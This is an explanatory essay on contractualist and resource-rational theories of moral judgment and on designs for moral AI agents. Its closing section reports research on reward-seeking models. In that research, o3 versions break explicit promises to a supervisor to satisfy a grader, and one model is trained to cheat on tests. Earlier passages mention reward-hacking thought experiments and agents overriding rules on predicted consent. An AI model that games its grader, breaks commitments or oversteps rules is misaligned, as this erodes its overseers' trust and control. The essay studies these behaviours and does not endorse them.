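Someone who opposes selling organs but accepts payment towards the donor's funeral follows a rule but makes an exception to it. Dividing moral thinking into rules and cost-benefit reasoning doesn't explain where people's rules come from, or how they know when to make exceptions. One proposal is that rules, calculations and exceptions all serve a single goal, and that people switch between them because some take less effort than others. If so, the brain could use several systems, as the lesion studies suggest, and still pursue one moral objective.

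### Agreement as the ideal

Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a psychological theory of this form in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is a family of philosophical theories in which an act is right if the people it affects would agree to it. Ideally, everyone with a stake in a decision would negotiate over that particular case. People rarely have the time or information for this, so Levine and colleagues propose that people use procedures that need less of both and usually come close to what a negotiation would have produced.

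To make the ideal precise, they borrow a result that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two rational bargainers should agree on the option with the largest product of gains:

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are what the two people get from the option, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are what they would get if the talks failed. Suppose they are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything without a deal. Giving all ten to the second person produces the most money, $20, but the product of their gains is 0 because the first person gains nothing. Giving each person five tokens produces only $15, but the product is 5 × 10 = 50, the highest possible. If the first person would get $2 without a deal, the highest product would come from giving that person six tokens (4 × 8 = 32), so a person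 with a better alternative gets a better deal. Real bargaining can end differently, and Levine and colleagues use Nash's solution mainly to illustrate what they mean by mutual benefit.

People can save effort by imagining the negotiation, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on a general standard so they don't have to negotiate every case. The standard may be how much each person's welfare counts, or a rule about a type of action.

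| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Two friends settle how to split a taxi fare | A hungry worker asks whether a colleague would mind losing a granola bar | A student assumes that lateness the professor ignored last time is acceptable today |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A child protests at getting less juice than her sister | Someone wonders whether refusing a favour would make a friend feel undervalued | Parents cut a cake so as to please each child equally |
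| A type of action | Fishermen agree on limits to their catch | A visitor asks what would happen if everyone picked the park's flowers | A driver obeys a parking rule |

Cost-benefit reasoning and rule-following both belong in the right-hand column. Someone who reasons about costs and benefits applies weights that people have already agreed on, explicitly or not. These weights depend on the situation. A kindergarten teacher, for example, gives a pupil's needs much more weight in the classroom than during the holidays. This would be odd if the teacher aimed to maximise everyone's welfare, but it makes sense if the teacher has agreed to look after the children during school hours.

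Promises support a similar argument about rules. Someone who maximised welfare would break a promise whenever this helped one person more than it hurt another. Levine and colleagues think ordinary intuition favours agreement instead, because a promise holds unless both parties agree to drop it, or would agree if they could discuss it.

### What if everyone did that?

Universalisation means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do this in threshold problems, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. For example, one fisherman might use a powerful new hook to catch more fish without doing harm, but the fish stock would collapse if the whole village used it.

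The question has to be about feeling free to act. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The model therefore uses *n*, the number of people who would act if they thought it permissible. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau[U(0)-U(n)]+\beta}}$$

where *U(n)* is the total welfare if *n* people act and *U(0)* is the total if nobody does. The parameter τ controls how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and a higher β makes the person less accepting in general.

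Suppose the village gains 2 units of welfare if one man uses the hook and loses 3 if all twenty fishermen do. With τ = 0.5 and β = 0, the chance of acceptance is 73% if nobody else wants to use the hook and 18% if everybody does. For someone who considers only the effects of the man's own use, the chance is 73% in both cases, as long as nobody else will actually use it.

The main experiment described 20 holidaymakers at a lake. The fish would be safe if fewer than three people used the hook and would die out if more than seven did. A man called John wanted to use it. In one version, nobody else was interested. In the other, everyone else wanted to use it but had decided against it to protect the fish. In both versions, John knew that nobody else would use the hook, so his use would do no harm. Of the roughly 600 people in the analysis, 76% judged John's use of the hook acceptable when nobody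 else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was.

The others' restraint might have suggested to participants that there was a norm against the hook. In another experiment, with 250 participants, the others were all interested in the hook but would not use it because they were committed to traditional methods. John's use of the hook was acceptable to 93% of participants when no number of users could harm the fish, and to 51% when more than five users would wipe them out. The others showed the same restraint in both versions, so a norm can't easily explain the gap.

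Participants could still have doubted that the others would hold back once they saw John's catch. Levine and colleagues used control questions to exclude people who didn't accept the story's premises. This removed 394 of the 1,000 people recruited for the main experiment, which makes the comparison cleaner but the sample less representative.

People also seem to consider everyone's welfare, not just whether John's plan would defeat itself. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would profit from a new motor oil whatever happened to the fish. The share who accepted his use of the oil still fell from 71% when nobody else was interested to 42% when everyone was.

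Most people did not universalise, however. When 350 people judged the story with six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, and their acceptance fell mainly around the danger point, whether that was between 4 and 7 users or between 10 and 13. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker pattern. Of 180 who judged two stories about taking something, such as a rock from a path, 14% objected only when everyone wanted one, and 6% only when nobody else did.

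John's act has the same consequences in both versions of the main experiment, so a moral objective that depends only on actual consequences can't reproduce the judgments of people who distinguish the two versions. The objective would also have to take account of what other people would like to do.

### What would the neighbour agree to?

Virtual bargaining means imagining what the affected people would agree to if they could talk. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied it with a story in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. A simple rule forbids this, but the neighbour might gladly accept a blue house in return for a share of a large payment.

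Suppose the stranger pays *M*, the neighbour would want at least *c* to put up with the damage, and Hank gives the neighbour *p*. Hank gains *M − p* and the neighbour gains *p − c*, so both can gain only if *M* is greater than *c*. Nash's product is largest when

$$p=\frac{M+c}{2}$$

If the stranger pays $1,000 and the neighbour would want $200, Hank should hand over $600, which leaves each of them $400 better off.

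The first experiment divided 360 people into six groups. Five groups read about offers ranging from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth read that the stranger had threatened the life of Hank's son. Each person judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated the least money Hank would accept for the same damage to his own property.

Participants accepted the damage more often when the offer was larger and less often when the compensation estimates were higher. Both effects were statistically significant. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect. A rule that treats worse damage as a worse violation predicts only the effect of the compensation estimates.

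These answers alone don't show that anyone imagined a bargain. A person who maximises total welfare would also accept the damage when *M* exceeds *c*, and a person who cares somewhat about the neighbour would show a similar pattern. Levine and colleagues therefore also asked how much of the money Hank owed the neighbour:

- A simple welfare maximiser has no preference about who keeps the money. One who thinks that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person would split it about evenly, whatever the damage.
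- Someone who cares about the neighbour would cover the damage, or hand over everything if the damage exceeds the offer, but has no particular reason to split the money evenly.
- People who imagine a bargain might settle on an even split, on the cost of the damage, or on the whole sum when the damage exceeds the offer.

Levine, Chater and colleagues report that virtual bargaining fitted people's judgments better than accounts based on rules or welfare. But it predicts payments only loosely. In the example above, Nash's formula gives $600, while the researchers' model predicts that some people will say $500 and others $200. They also acknowledge that a mixture of the two rival models would predict the same three favourite amounts, so the payments are better evidence against either rival alone than against a mixture of the two.

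Strict rule-following was also common. In the first experiment, 59.7% of participants judged every act they read about unacceptable.

### Jumping the queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when it is acceptable to jump a queue, a more familiar situation than Hank's offer. They wanted to help machines recognise exceptions to rules. They recruited 407 people and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one deli scenario, for example, a customer had dropped a spoon and wanted a new one. In another, a customer had just walked in and wanted to order a sandwich.

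Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person who jumped, the people at the front, middle and back, and everyone in the queue combined. Finally, they judged how things would go if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. Every rating ran from −50 (greatest harm) to +50 (greatest benefit).

Acceptance varied by degrees between scenarios. A simple exception for people who don't want the main service, such as the customer with the spoon, could not explain this. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone jumping the queue correlated most strongly with people's judgments. Whether participants gave the ratings before or after the judgments made no significant difference. However, the same people gave both, so some may have rated the imagined outcome to match a verdict they had already reached.

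*Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* attributes judgments about when someone may skip a queue to universalisation, virtual bargaining and thinking about what the queue is for. In an example from Levine, Chater and colleagues, a customer who received the wrong coffee may go straight back to the counter, but a customer in a hurry may not, even if both would benefit equally. The queue's purpose explains the difference. It makes people give time as well as money for their coffee, and the customer with the wrong coffee has already waited.

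### Breadth, depth and regret

The Bounded Morality framework of Kanwal and colleagues also treats moral thinking as an approximation to one ideal, but the ideal is welfare. It is a theoretical framework, not an experiment, and its purpose is to describe the trade-offs that any agent with limited resources must face. The ideal value of a course of action is the endless discounted sum of welfare that Kanwal and colleagues use as their moral objective. An agent that can look only *H* steps ahead uses a shorter sum:

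$$\hat{M}_H(\alpha,\omega)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,U(s(t))$$

Apart from *H*, the symbols are those of the full sum, with *U* for welfare and γ for the discount. Kanwal and colleagues call *H* the depth of the reasoning. Its breadth, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups the agent represents plus the number of relations between them. In their simplest model, the cost of thinking is

$$k_1 b+k_2 bH^{p}$$

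where *k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub> and *p* depend on how hard it is to represent the situation and to look ahead. If all three are 1 and the agent can afford a cost of 60, it can represent 5 elements and look 11 steps ahead, or represent 20 and look only 2 steps ahead.

Regret measures the loss from a poor approximation. It is the ideal value of the best course of action minus the ideal value of the one the agent chose:

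$$R=M^{*}(\alpha_{\text{best}},\omega)-M^{*}(\alpha_{\text{chosen}},\omega)$$

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate regret with the example of a moderator of a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. Sanctioning people makes them less extreme immediately but also causes resentment, which later spreads through their contacts. The values below are negative because the welfare function subtracts polarisation and disagreement.

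| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well, because the resentment hasn't yet spread. The regret is about 0.32, the difference between the two values in the last row. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. A moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as one group can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead the moderator looks.

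In this framework, ethical theories are strategies for different conditions. Utilitarian reasoning covers many people with a simple sum, while deontological reasoning saves effort by ruling out some actions before comparing the rest. Contractualist reasoning means considering a few people in depth and choosing the option that is best for whoever fares worst. Virtue ethics means acting from trained dispositions without looking ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures and use them to argue that people with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited effort differently, and that artificial agents should not simply imitate human judgments.

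### Agreement or total welfare

Contractualism is the ideal in one of these theories and a shortcut in the other. The choice of ideal can greatly change how the ten tokens are divided. Maximising total money gives all ten to the second person, and maximising Nash's product gives each person five. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible gives the first person about 6.7 tokens, so each person gets about $6.67.

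The two ideals are nevertheless closer mathematically than they look. The option with the largest product of gains also has the largest sum of the logarithms of those gains, so an agreement of Nash's kind maximises a total with one term for each person, as a welfare function does. If Kanwal and colleagues put these logarithms into *U*, both theories would give the same result for a one-off decision. The dispute is then about what the total should contain, especially whether it should depend on what each person would get if the talks failed.

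Because of that dependence, the two ideals lead to different predictions about a person who badly needs a deal. That person should often get more if the ideal is welfare, but may get less if it is agreement, because a desperate bargainer can't hold out. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, treat unequal bargaining power as a strong test of contractualism and report that moral judgments respond to it. The fishing experiments can't separate the ideals, because everyone would lose if everyone used the hook, so a welfare maximiser and a group of bargainers would both forbid it.

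Other judgments count against agreement as the only ideal. Many people think it wrong to employ someone for a tiny wage in terrible conditions, even if the worker accepts because the alternatives are worse. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that a simple appeal to agreement doesn't explain this. Nor does it explain why parents feel obliged to care for infants, who have almost no bargaining power, or why people condemn victimless acts. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of these judgments arise when people extend standards from ordinary dealings to cases where nobody could bargain. Others may come from imagining an agreement between people who don't know what their position in society will be.

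In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds judgments about animals and future people to the list, and argues that rival theories can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier contrast contractualism with global consequentialism, which evaluates rules and motives as well as acts by their consequences. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They say that the criticisms helped clarify the theory's limits, and they revise some of their ideas.

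These cases do not refute Levine and colleagues, who never claimed that agreement explains all of morality. But the cases mean that the theory, as it stands, doesn't establish optimising in the content sense.

### Explaining any judgment after the fact

A theory of shortcuts could end up fitting any behaviour. Suppose a rule has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, and the mistake would mean a loss of 20 units. Thinking the case through would then save 2 units on average. If the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 3 units, a resource-rational person follows the rule, and if it is equivalent to losing 1, they think. An observer who doesn't know how much effort the thinking takes can call either response resource-rational.

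Levine, Chater and colleagues reduce this danger by predicting that people will put in more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain personally from renegotiating. Hank's situation is very unusual, and some of the offers were enormous, yet most participants rejected every act they read about, which seems to count against the theory. A defender could reply that participants had nothing at stake when reading a story, or that they valued a reputation for respecting property. Both replies are plausible, but unless someone measures these costs and benefits independently, no result could count against the theory.

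Researchers could estimate how strongly effort deters people in one task and use that to predict their judgments in another. This requires a more exact model, and Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work towards a probabilistic one in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, point out that the theory also needs a formal account of how the mind represents a contract, and suggest that small probabilistic programs could provide one. Better estimates of effort may not be enough, however. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process a person uses.

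The theory also has to make a prediction that distinguishes it from the view that moral judgment comes from several independent systems. If all the procedures approximate one ideal, their answers should tend to converge as thinking becomes easier. Someone with plenty of time and full information should find that the rule, the calculation and the imagined bargain increasingly agree, or should revise whichever one disagrees with the others. If the systems have separate goals, more thought might only make the conflict between them clearer.

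Another test is to change what people would agree to. Suppose everyone in a town comes to like having their house painted by surprise. People who judge by imagining a bargain should accept this at once, while the rule against touching a neighbour's house may take longer to weaken. The rule should eventually give way if it exists to approximate agreement, but if it comes from a separate aversion learned through punishment, it could persist for as long as nobody unlearns that aversion.

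The 73% of participants who gave fixed answers in the experiment about John's hook would be especially informative. If they were saving effort, higher stakes should make some of them consider how many others want the hook, but this might not happen if they have a different moral aim.

The theory can accommodate the preference reversals that Landy and colleagues found. Choosing between two killings might prompt one shortcut, and filling in a number might prompt another. A person could then contradict themselves, and so fail to optimise in the choice sense, even though both answers roughly approximated the same ideal. But the theory did not predict which killing people would favour in response to each question, so the reversals give it little support.

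### Looking for the ideal in the brain

The brain imaging that Levine, Chater and colleagues cite concerns moral decisions about other people's welfare, which often engage much the same regions as self-interested choices. This supports the idea that people calculate outcomes, but not the further claim that the calculation stands in for an agreement. The experiments on fishing, property and queues recorded people's judgments, not their brain activity.

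The lesion studies don't settle the matter either, because different brain regions could contribute in different ways whether the brain uses several shortcuts or pursues several independent goals.

A more informative experiment would scan people as they judged John's hook, and would vary the number of interested fishermen but not what actually happens. If the brain computes the universalised value, some region's activity should track the difference between *U(0)* and *U(n)*, and change sharply around the danger point. Disrupting that activity should make people judge the two versions of the story alike.

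Patients with damage to the hippocampus could provide a further test because they find it hard to imagine scenes. If virtual bargaining depends on picturing a conversation with the neighbour, these patients should respond less than others to the size of the stranger's offer, but they should still know and apply the rule about other people's property.

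## What the evidence implies for the design of artificial agents

Until someone runs experiments like these, engineers who want an agent to judge roughly as people do must choose a design without knowing whether one ideal lies behind human morality. Each of the main designs assumes a picture of how people judge:

| Design | Picture of human morality |
|---|---|
| A single reward | One quantity ranks every act |
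| Weights inferred from choices | People add up weighted considerations, and their choices reveal the weights |
| Separate objectives | People hold several values and balance them differently as circumstances change |
| Rules that a simulated agreement can override | Rules are shortcuts to what people would agree to |
| Social teaching signals | Inborn reactions to other people train whatever values a person ends up with |

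An agent can match people's moral judgments even if its design assumes a false account of how people make them, just as a weighted sum can give the same answers as a veto on a finite list of questions. The accuracy of that account matters more in cases unlike those in the agent's training.

### A single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues proposed that intelligence could arise from maximising reward, a single number, or scalar, that an agent receives as it acts. If the number rises when the agent helps someone and falls when it hurts them, the agent should learn to help. In their view, the agent can still have many goals, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

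Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals don't pursue a single reward. Evolution favours reproduction, but it has produced animals that separately seek food, water, company and relief from pain. Even salt has several signals, from taste receptors to detectors in the blood. Dopamine can't be the single reward, because it signals prediction errors rather than reward itself. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the vmPFC may hold something like a common currency, but point out that its exchange rates change, so that food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal.

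Changes in the rate at which the brain trades one good for another are good evidence against a reward with fixed weights, but a single function could still produce them if hunger were one of its inputs. Most of this biology also concerns bodily needs, so it provides little evidence about morality.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to specify a moral reward. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity to make more. On a smaller scale, an agent that trades a household's solar power could learn to submit bluff bids because they lower the bill. A moral reward would have to penalise every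 such tactic in advance and by the right amount.

### Weights inferred from people's choices

Instead of writing the weights down, engineers can estimate them from what people choose. An early attempt came from Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their model describes the people each choice would save by 18 features, such as being a child or crossing on a red light, and adds up the features with weights:

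$$u=\sum_{d} w_d f_d \qquad P(\text{swerve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}}-u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

Here *f<sub>d</sub>* is how many of those saved have feature *d*, and *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight a visitor gives it. In an invented example, a visitor's weights are 1 for each person, 0.5 extra for a child and −0.4 for anyone crossing on red. Swerving would save three pedestrians crossing on red, which scores 1.8. Staying on course would save two adults and a child in the car, which scores 3.5. Under the model, this visitor has a 15% chance of choosing to swerve.

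Thirteen answers are not much data for estimating 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues treated each person's weights as a variation on the average for their group, and also estimated which weights tend to go together. Someone who gives great weight to infants, for instance, probably gives great weight to pregnant women too. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as they raised the number of people from 4 to 128, but those from a version that treated each person as unrelated to the rest did not.

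In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer scenarios in which the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model describes how people resolve dilemmas, but the evidence is weak because almost any account in which people compare two options predicts slower answers when the options are close.

Language models also learn from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score highly. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who puts career before family makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or other people's expectations. The comparisons also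 leave out people's reasons, for example that honesty matters because it makes trust possible, so an agent has little to guide it in a new kind of case.

Engineers could discard the distorted choices, but as Edelman and colleagues point out, deciding which ones are distorted already requires a view about what people really value. Given the preference reversals that Landy and colleagues found, the inferred weights would also depend on how the engineers asked the questions.

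### A compromise that no weighting picks

Scoring options by a weighted sum of values also rules out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where the first number measures how well the option respects rights and the second how much good it does. If the first value has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the options' totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). One of the weights must be at least a half, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 5 and beats the compromise, which scores 4.

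| Option | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower of the two values | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | **5** | **7** | 0 | 3.16 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |
| (0, 10) | **5** | 3 | 0 | 3.16 |

Maximin looks only at the lower value and picks the compromise. So does an equally weighted sum of square roots.

Vamplew and colleagues have cases like this in mind when they argue that linear weighting limits what an agent can do. The limit comes from the linearity rather than from using a single number, since the sum of square roots is also a single number. The rightness function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to judgments about war has the same form. People's willingness to compromise is therefore evidence against a linear moral objective, but they could still be optimising a single nonlinear one.

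Pooling people's preferences can prevent the compromise from being chosen in a similar way. According to *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers, naive training on human feedback behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. If 60 of 100 raters care only about the first value and 40 only about the second, (10, 0) gets 120 points, the compromise (4, 4) gets 100 and (0, 10) gets 80. An even split produces a three-way tie. However the raters split between the two values, the compromise never wins outright, although every rater prefers it to the other side's favourite.

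Non-linear functions complicate matters when an agent acts repeatedly. Over two days, the agent could take the compromise twice, for a total of (8, 8), or take one extreme each day, for a total of (10, 10). Adding the square roots of the totals favours the extremes, by 6.32 to 5.66. Adding the square roots day by day favours the compromise, by 8 to 6.32. Engineers must decide whether the agent should be balanced in every decision or only over time. If they choose balance over time, the agent has to keep track of its past acts, because the value of each new act depends on them.

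Engineers already use non-linear rules. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) lists max-min objectives, which work like maximin, among existing ways to serve people with different preferences. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Chebyshev scalarisation as a way to keep safety above a required level. In its usual form, this rule minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. In the example, with (10, 10) as the ideal and equal weights, the options' largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10, so this rule also picks the compromise. On its own, however, it only makes the largest shortfall as small as the available options allow, so it still picks an option when all of them are unsafe.

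### Several objectives kept separate

Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent a separate reward for each objective. A self-driving car might have rewards for saving time, saving energy and avoiding harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. The agent learns how to behave well under many possible trade-offs between these rewards. A person or a rule then selects a trade-off, the agent acts on it, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the trade-off.

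Tracking each objective separately makes it much easier to change the agent's priorities. An agent that has learned from one combined reward must learn again if the weights change, whereas one that has tracked each objective can switch almost at once. It can also report what it gave up, such as four minutes of travel time to lower the risk to a cyclist, and recognise a trade-off it has never faced. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animals against production. The system could call a human or shut down safely if there is time before the parrot flies into the machinery.

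Later designs learn the list itself from people. *LEMUR* learns a separate reward model for each party an agent serves, then looks for an explicit compromise between them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a society's values as a list of rewards, each of which ranks courses of action by how well they fit one value. Some designs keep the aims separate only at first. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), a program predicts separate scores for different aims, such as safety, then combines them into the single number that trains the language model.

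The main objection is that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so something has to settle conflicts between its objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and use a utility function, a formula that ranks combinations of rewards. If that function ranks every option consistently, the agent optimises a single objective in the choice sense. Keeping the objectives separate still gives people a record they can inspect and weights they can change. These are good engineering reasons to build agents this way, and they would hold even if the human brain turned out to compute one total.

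Vamplew and colleagues also say that a single number can't represent lexical priority, but that is true only when the first consideration varies continuously.

### Rules that a simulated agreement can override

In the theory that people use rules and calculations as shortcuts to what everyone would agree to, the hard part is choosing a shortcut. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose giving an artificial agent the same set of shortcuts and a formula for choosing between them. The agent picks the method *m* with the highest

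$$E\left[\prod_{i}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is what person *i* gains from it, *C* is the cost of using the method, and *E* marks an average over what the agent doesn't know. Suppose that following a rule costs nothing and gives two people gains of 1 each, while simulating a negotiation would give them 3 each at a cost of 2. Following the rule scores 1 and simulating scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the agent simulates. If both methods led to the same arrangement, it would save the cost and follow the rule.

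The formula has a technical flaw, because subtracting a cost from the product makes the result depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. Nash's solution does not depend on those units. Suppose the product is 1 for following the rule and 9 for simulating, and simulating has a cost of 9. The rule then scores higher, 1 to 0. If the units are half the size, every gain doubles and the products become 4 and 36. Simulating now scores higher, 18 to 4, even if its cost also doubles. An engineer would have to choose the units first, which means deciding how to compare one person's gains with another's.

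Levine and colleagues tested the general idea with four language models and 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. Breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved in half of the cases, and only the rule-breaker in the other half. When instructed to follow rules, the models used little computation and did well when only the rule-breaker would benefit, but badly when everyone would. When instructed to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. When instructed to choose between the two methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, their results fell in between. The benefit of this last set of instructions was clearest for the smallest model, o4-mini.

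"Right" here means matching the answers that the researchers wrote themselves, using the contractualist ideal. The experiment shows that language models can apply the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory matches human judgment. Many people might score poorly on the cases that call for breaking a rule, given how few accepted any damage in the story about Hank and his neighbour. Their caution is reasonable, too. An agent that opens a private file because it predicts the owner's consent does wrong whenever the prediction is mistaken, and the owner isn't there to correct it.

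In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) design a different kind of contractualist agent. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from one person, on their own behalf, and be one that anybody in the same position could make.

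In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner:

1. Each person's reasons get a weight. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's autonomy, which more information would increase, has a weight of 2.
2. Any reason with a weight below 2 drops out. The partner's own privacy, with a weight of 1, does not count.
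3. Each remaining reason must satisfy some factual conditions before it can support a verdict. A privacy objection, for instance, must come from the person whose information it is.
4. The strongest reason wins. Since 3 is greater than 2, the assistant keeps the secret.

The agent never adds reasons together, so the smoker's reason of weight 3 would still win if ten relatives each had a reason of weight 2 to know. Under this "winner takes control" design, the agent reaches no verdict in the switch dilemma, whereas most people choose to save the five. The one worker and each of the five have equally strong reasons not to die, so under the agent's rules their arguments defeat each other.

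Marcos-Vidal and colleagues illustrate the framework but don't test it on people or a working robot. They acknowledge that it evaluates one act at a time, can't identify a value its designers left out, and lets people get the outcome they want by exaggerating their weights.

### The brain's social teaching signals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, would copy the signals that teach people to care about one another, rather than people's finished judgments. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies inborn drives and rewards. Vamplew and colleagues cite an account by Byrnes in which even dopamine carries three kinds of signal: one about basic goals, one about movements and one that corrects predictions.

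Byrnes has to explain how an inborn circuit could reward kindness. The circuit can't contain the instruction "feel good when a friend is happy", because people learn the concept of a friend, and the neurons that represent it differ from brain to brain. He tentatively proposes that imagining a friend's pain briefly triggers a faint version of a person's own response to pain. Inborn circuits could detect this response, together with signs that the person is thinking about someone else, and send back a reward or punishment. Over years, the learning part of the brain would build habits and values from these signals. An engineer who knew how the circuit worked could write a similar reward function and train an agent with it.

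This describes morality in the learning sense. It fits Blair's proposal that children learn from other people's distress, and it fits the distinct brain signals that Lockwood and colleagues found when volunteers spared a stranger a shock. But those signals appeared in the cortex and thalamus during a simple task, and they don't identify the inborn circuit that Byrnes's account requires.

Nobody has mapped that circuit, which is the main objection to building on it. Human social drives also include envy, spite and the pursuit of status. An engineer could try to leave these out, but nobody knows whether compassion would develop normally without them. Even the right signals would not be enough by themselves, because people with similar drives grow up with very different values.

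### The objective in training and the objective of the agent

Every one of these designs could fail even if its objective were perfect, because training rewards an agent's behaviour regardless of the reasons behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both strategies earned full reward, and they led to different results only when the coin was placed elsewhere.

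Evolution is a larger example. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the animals it shaped for reproduction need not represent reproduction as a goal.

An agent can also go wrong in the opposite way, by pursuing the reward too closely. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Unlike the man who learned honesty through punishment and now returns wallets that nobody could trace, a reward-seeker is like a man who returns a wallet only if he thinks someone will check. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of agent behave identically.

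To tell them apart, the researchers took two copies of the same language model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that the leaders shared it. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

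The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so most of the gap came from the documents about an honest grader. The later versions also sided more with the grader in choices of coding style, where neither option is better. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

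Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

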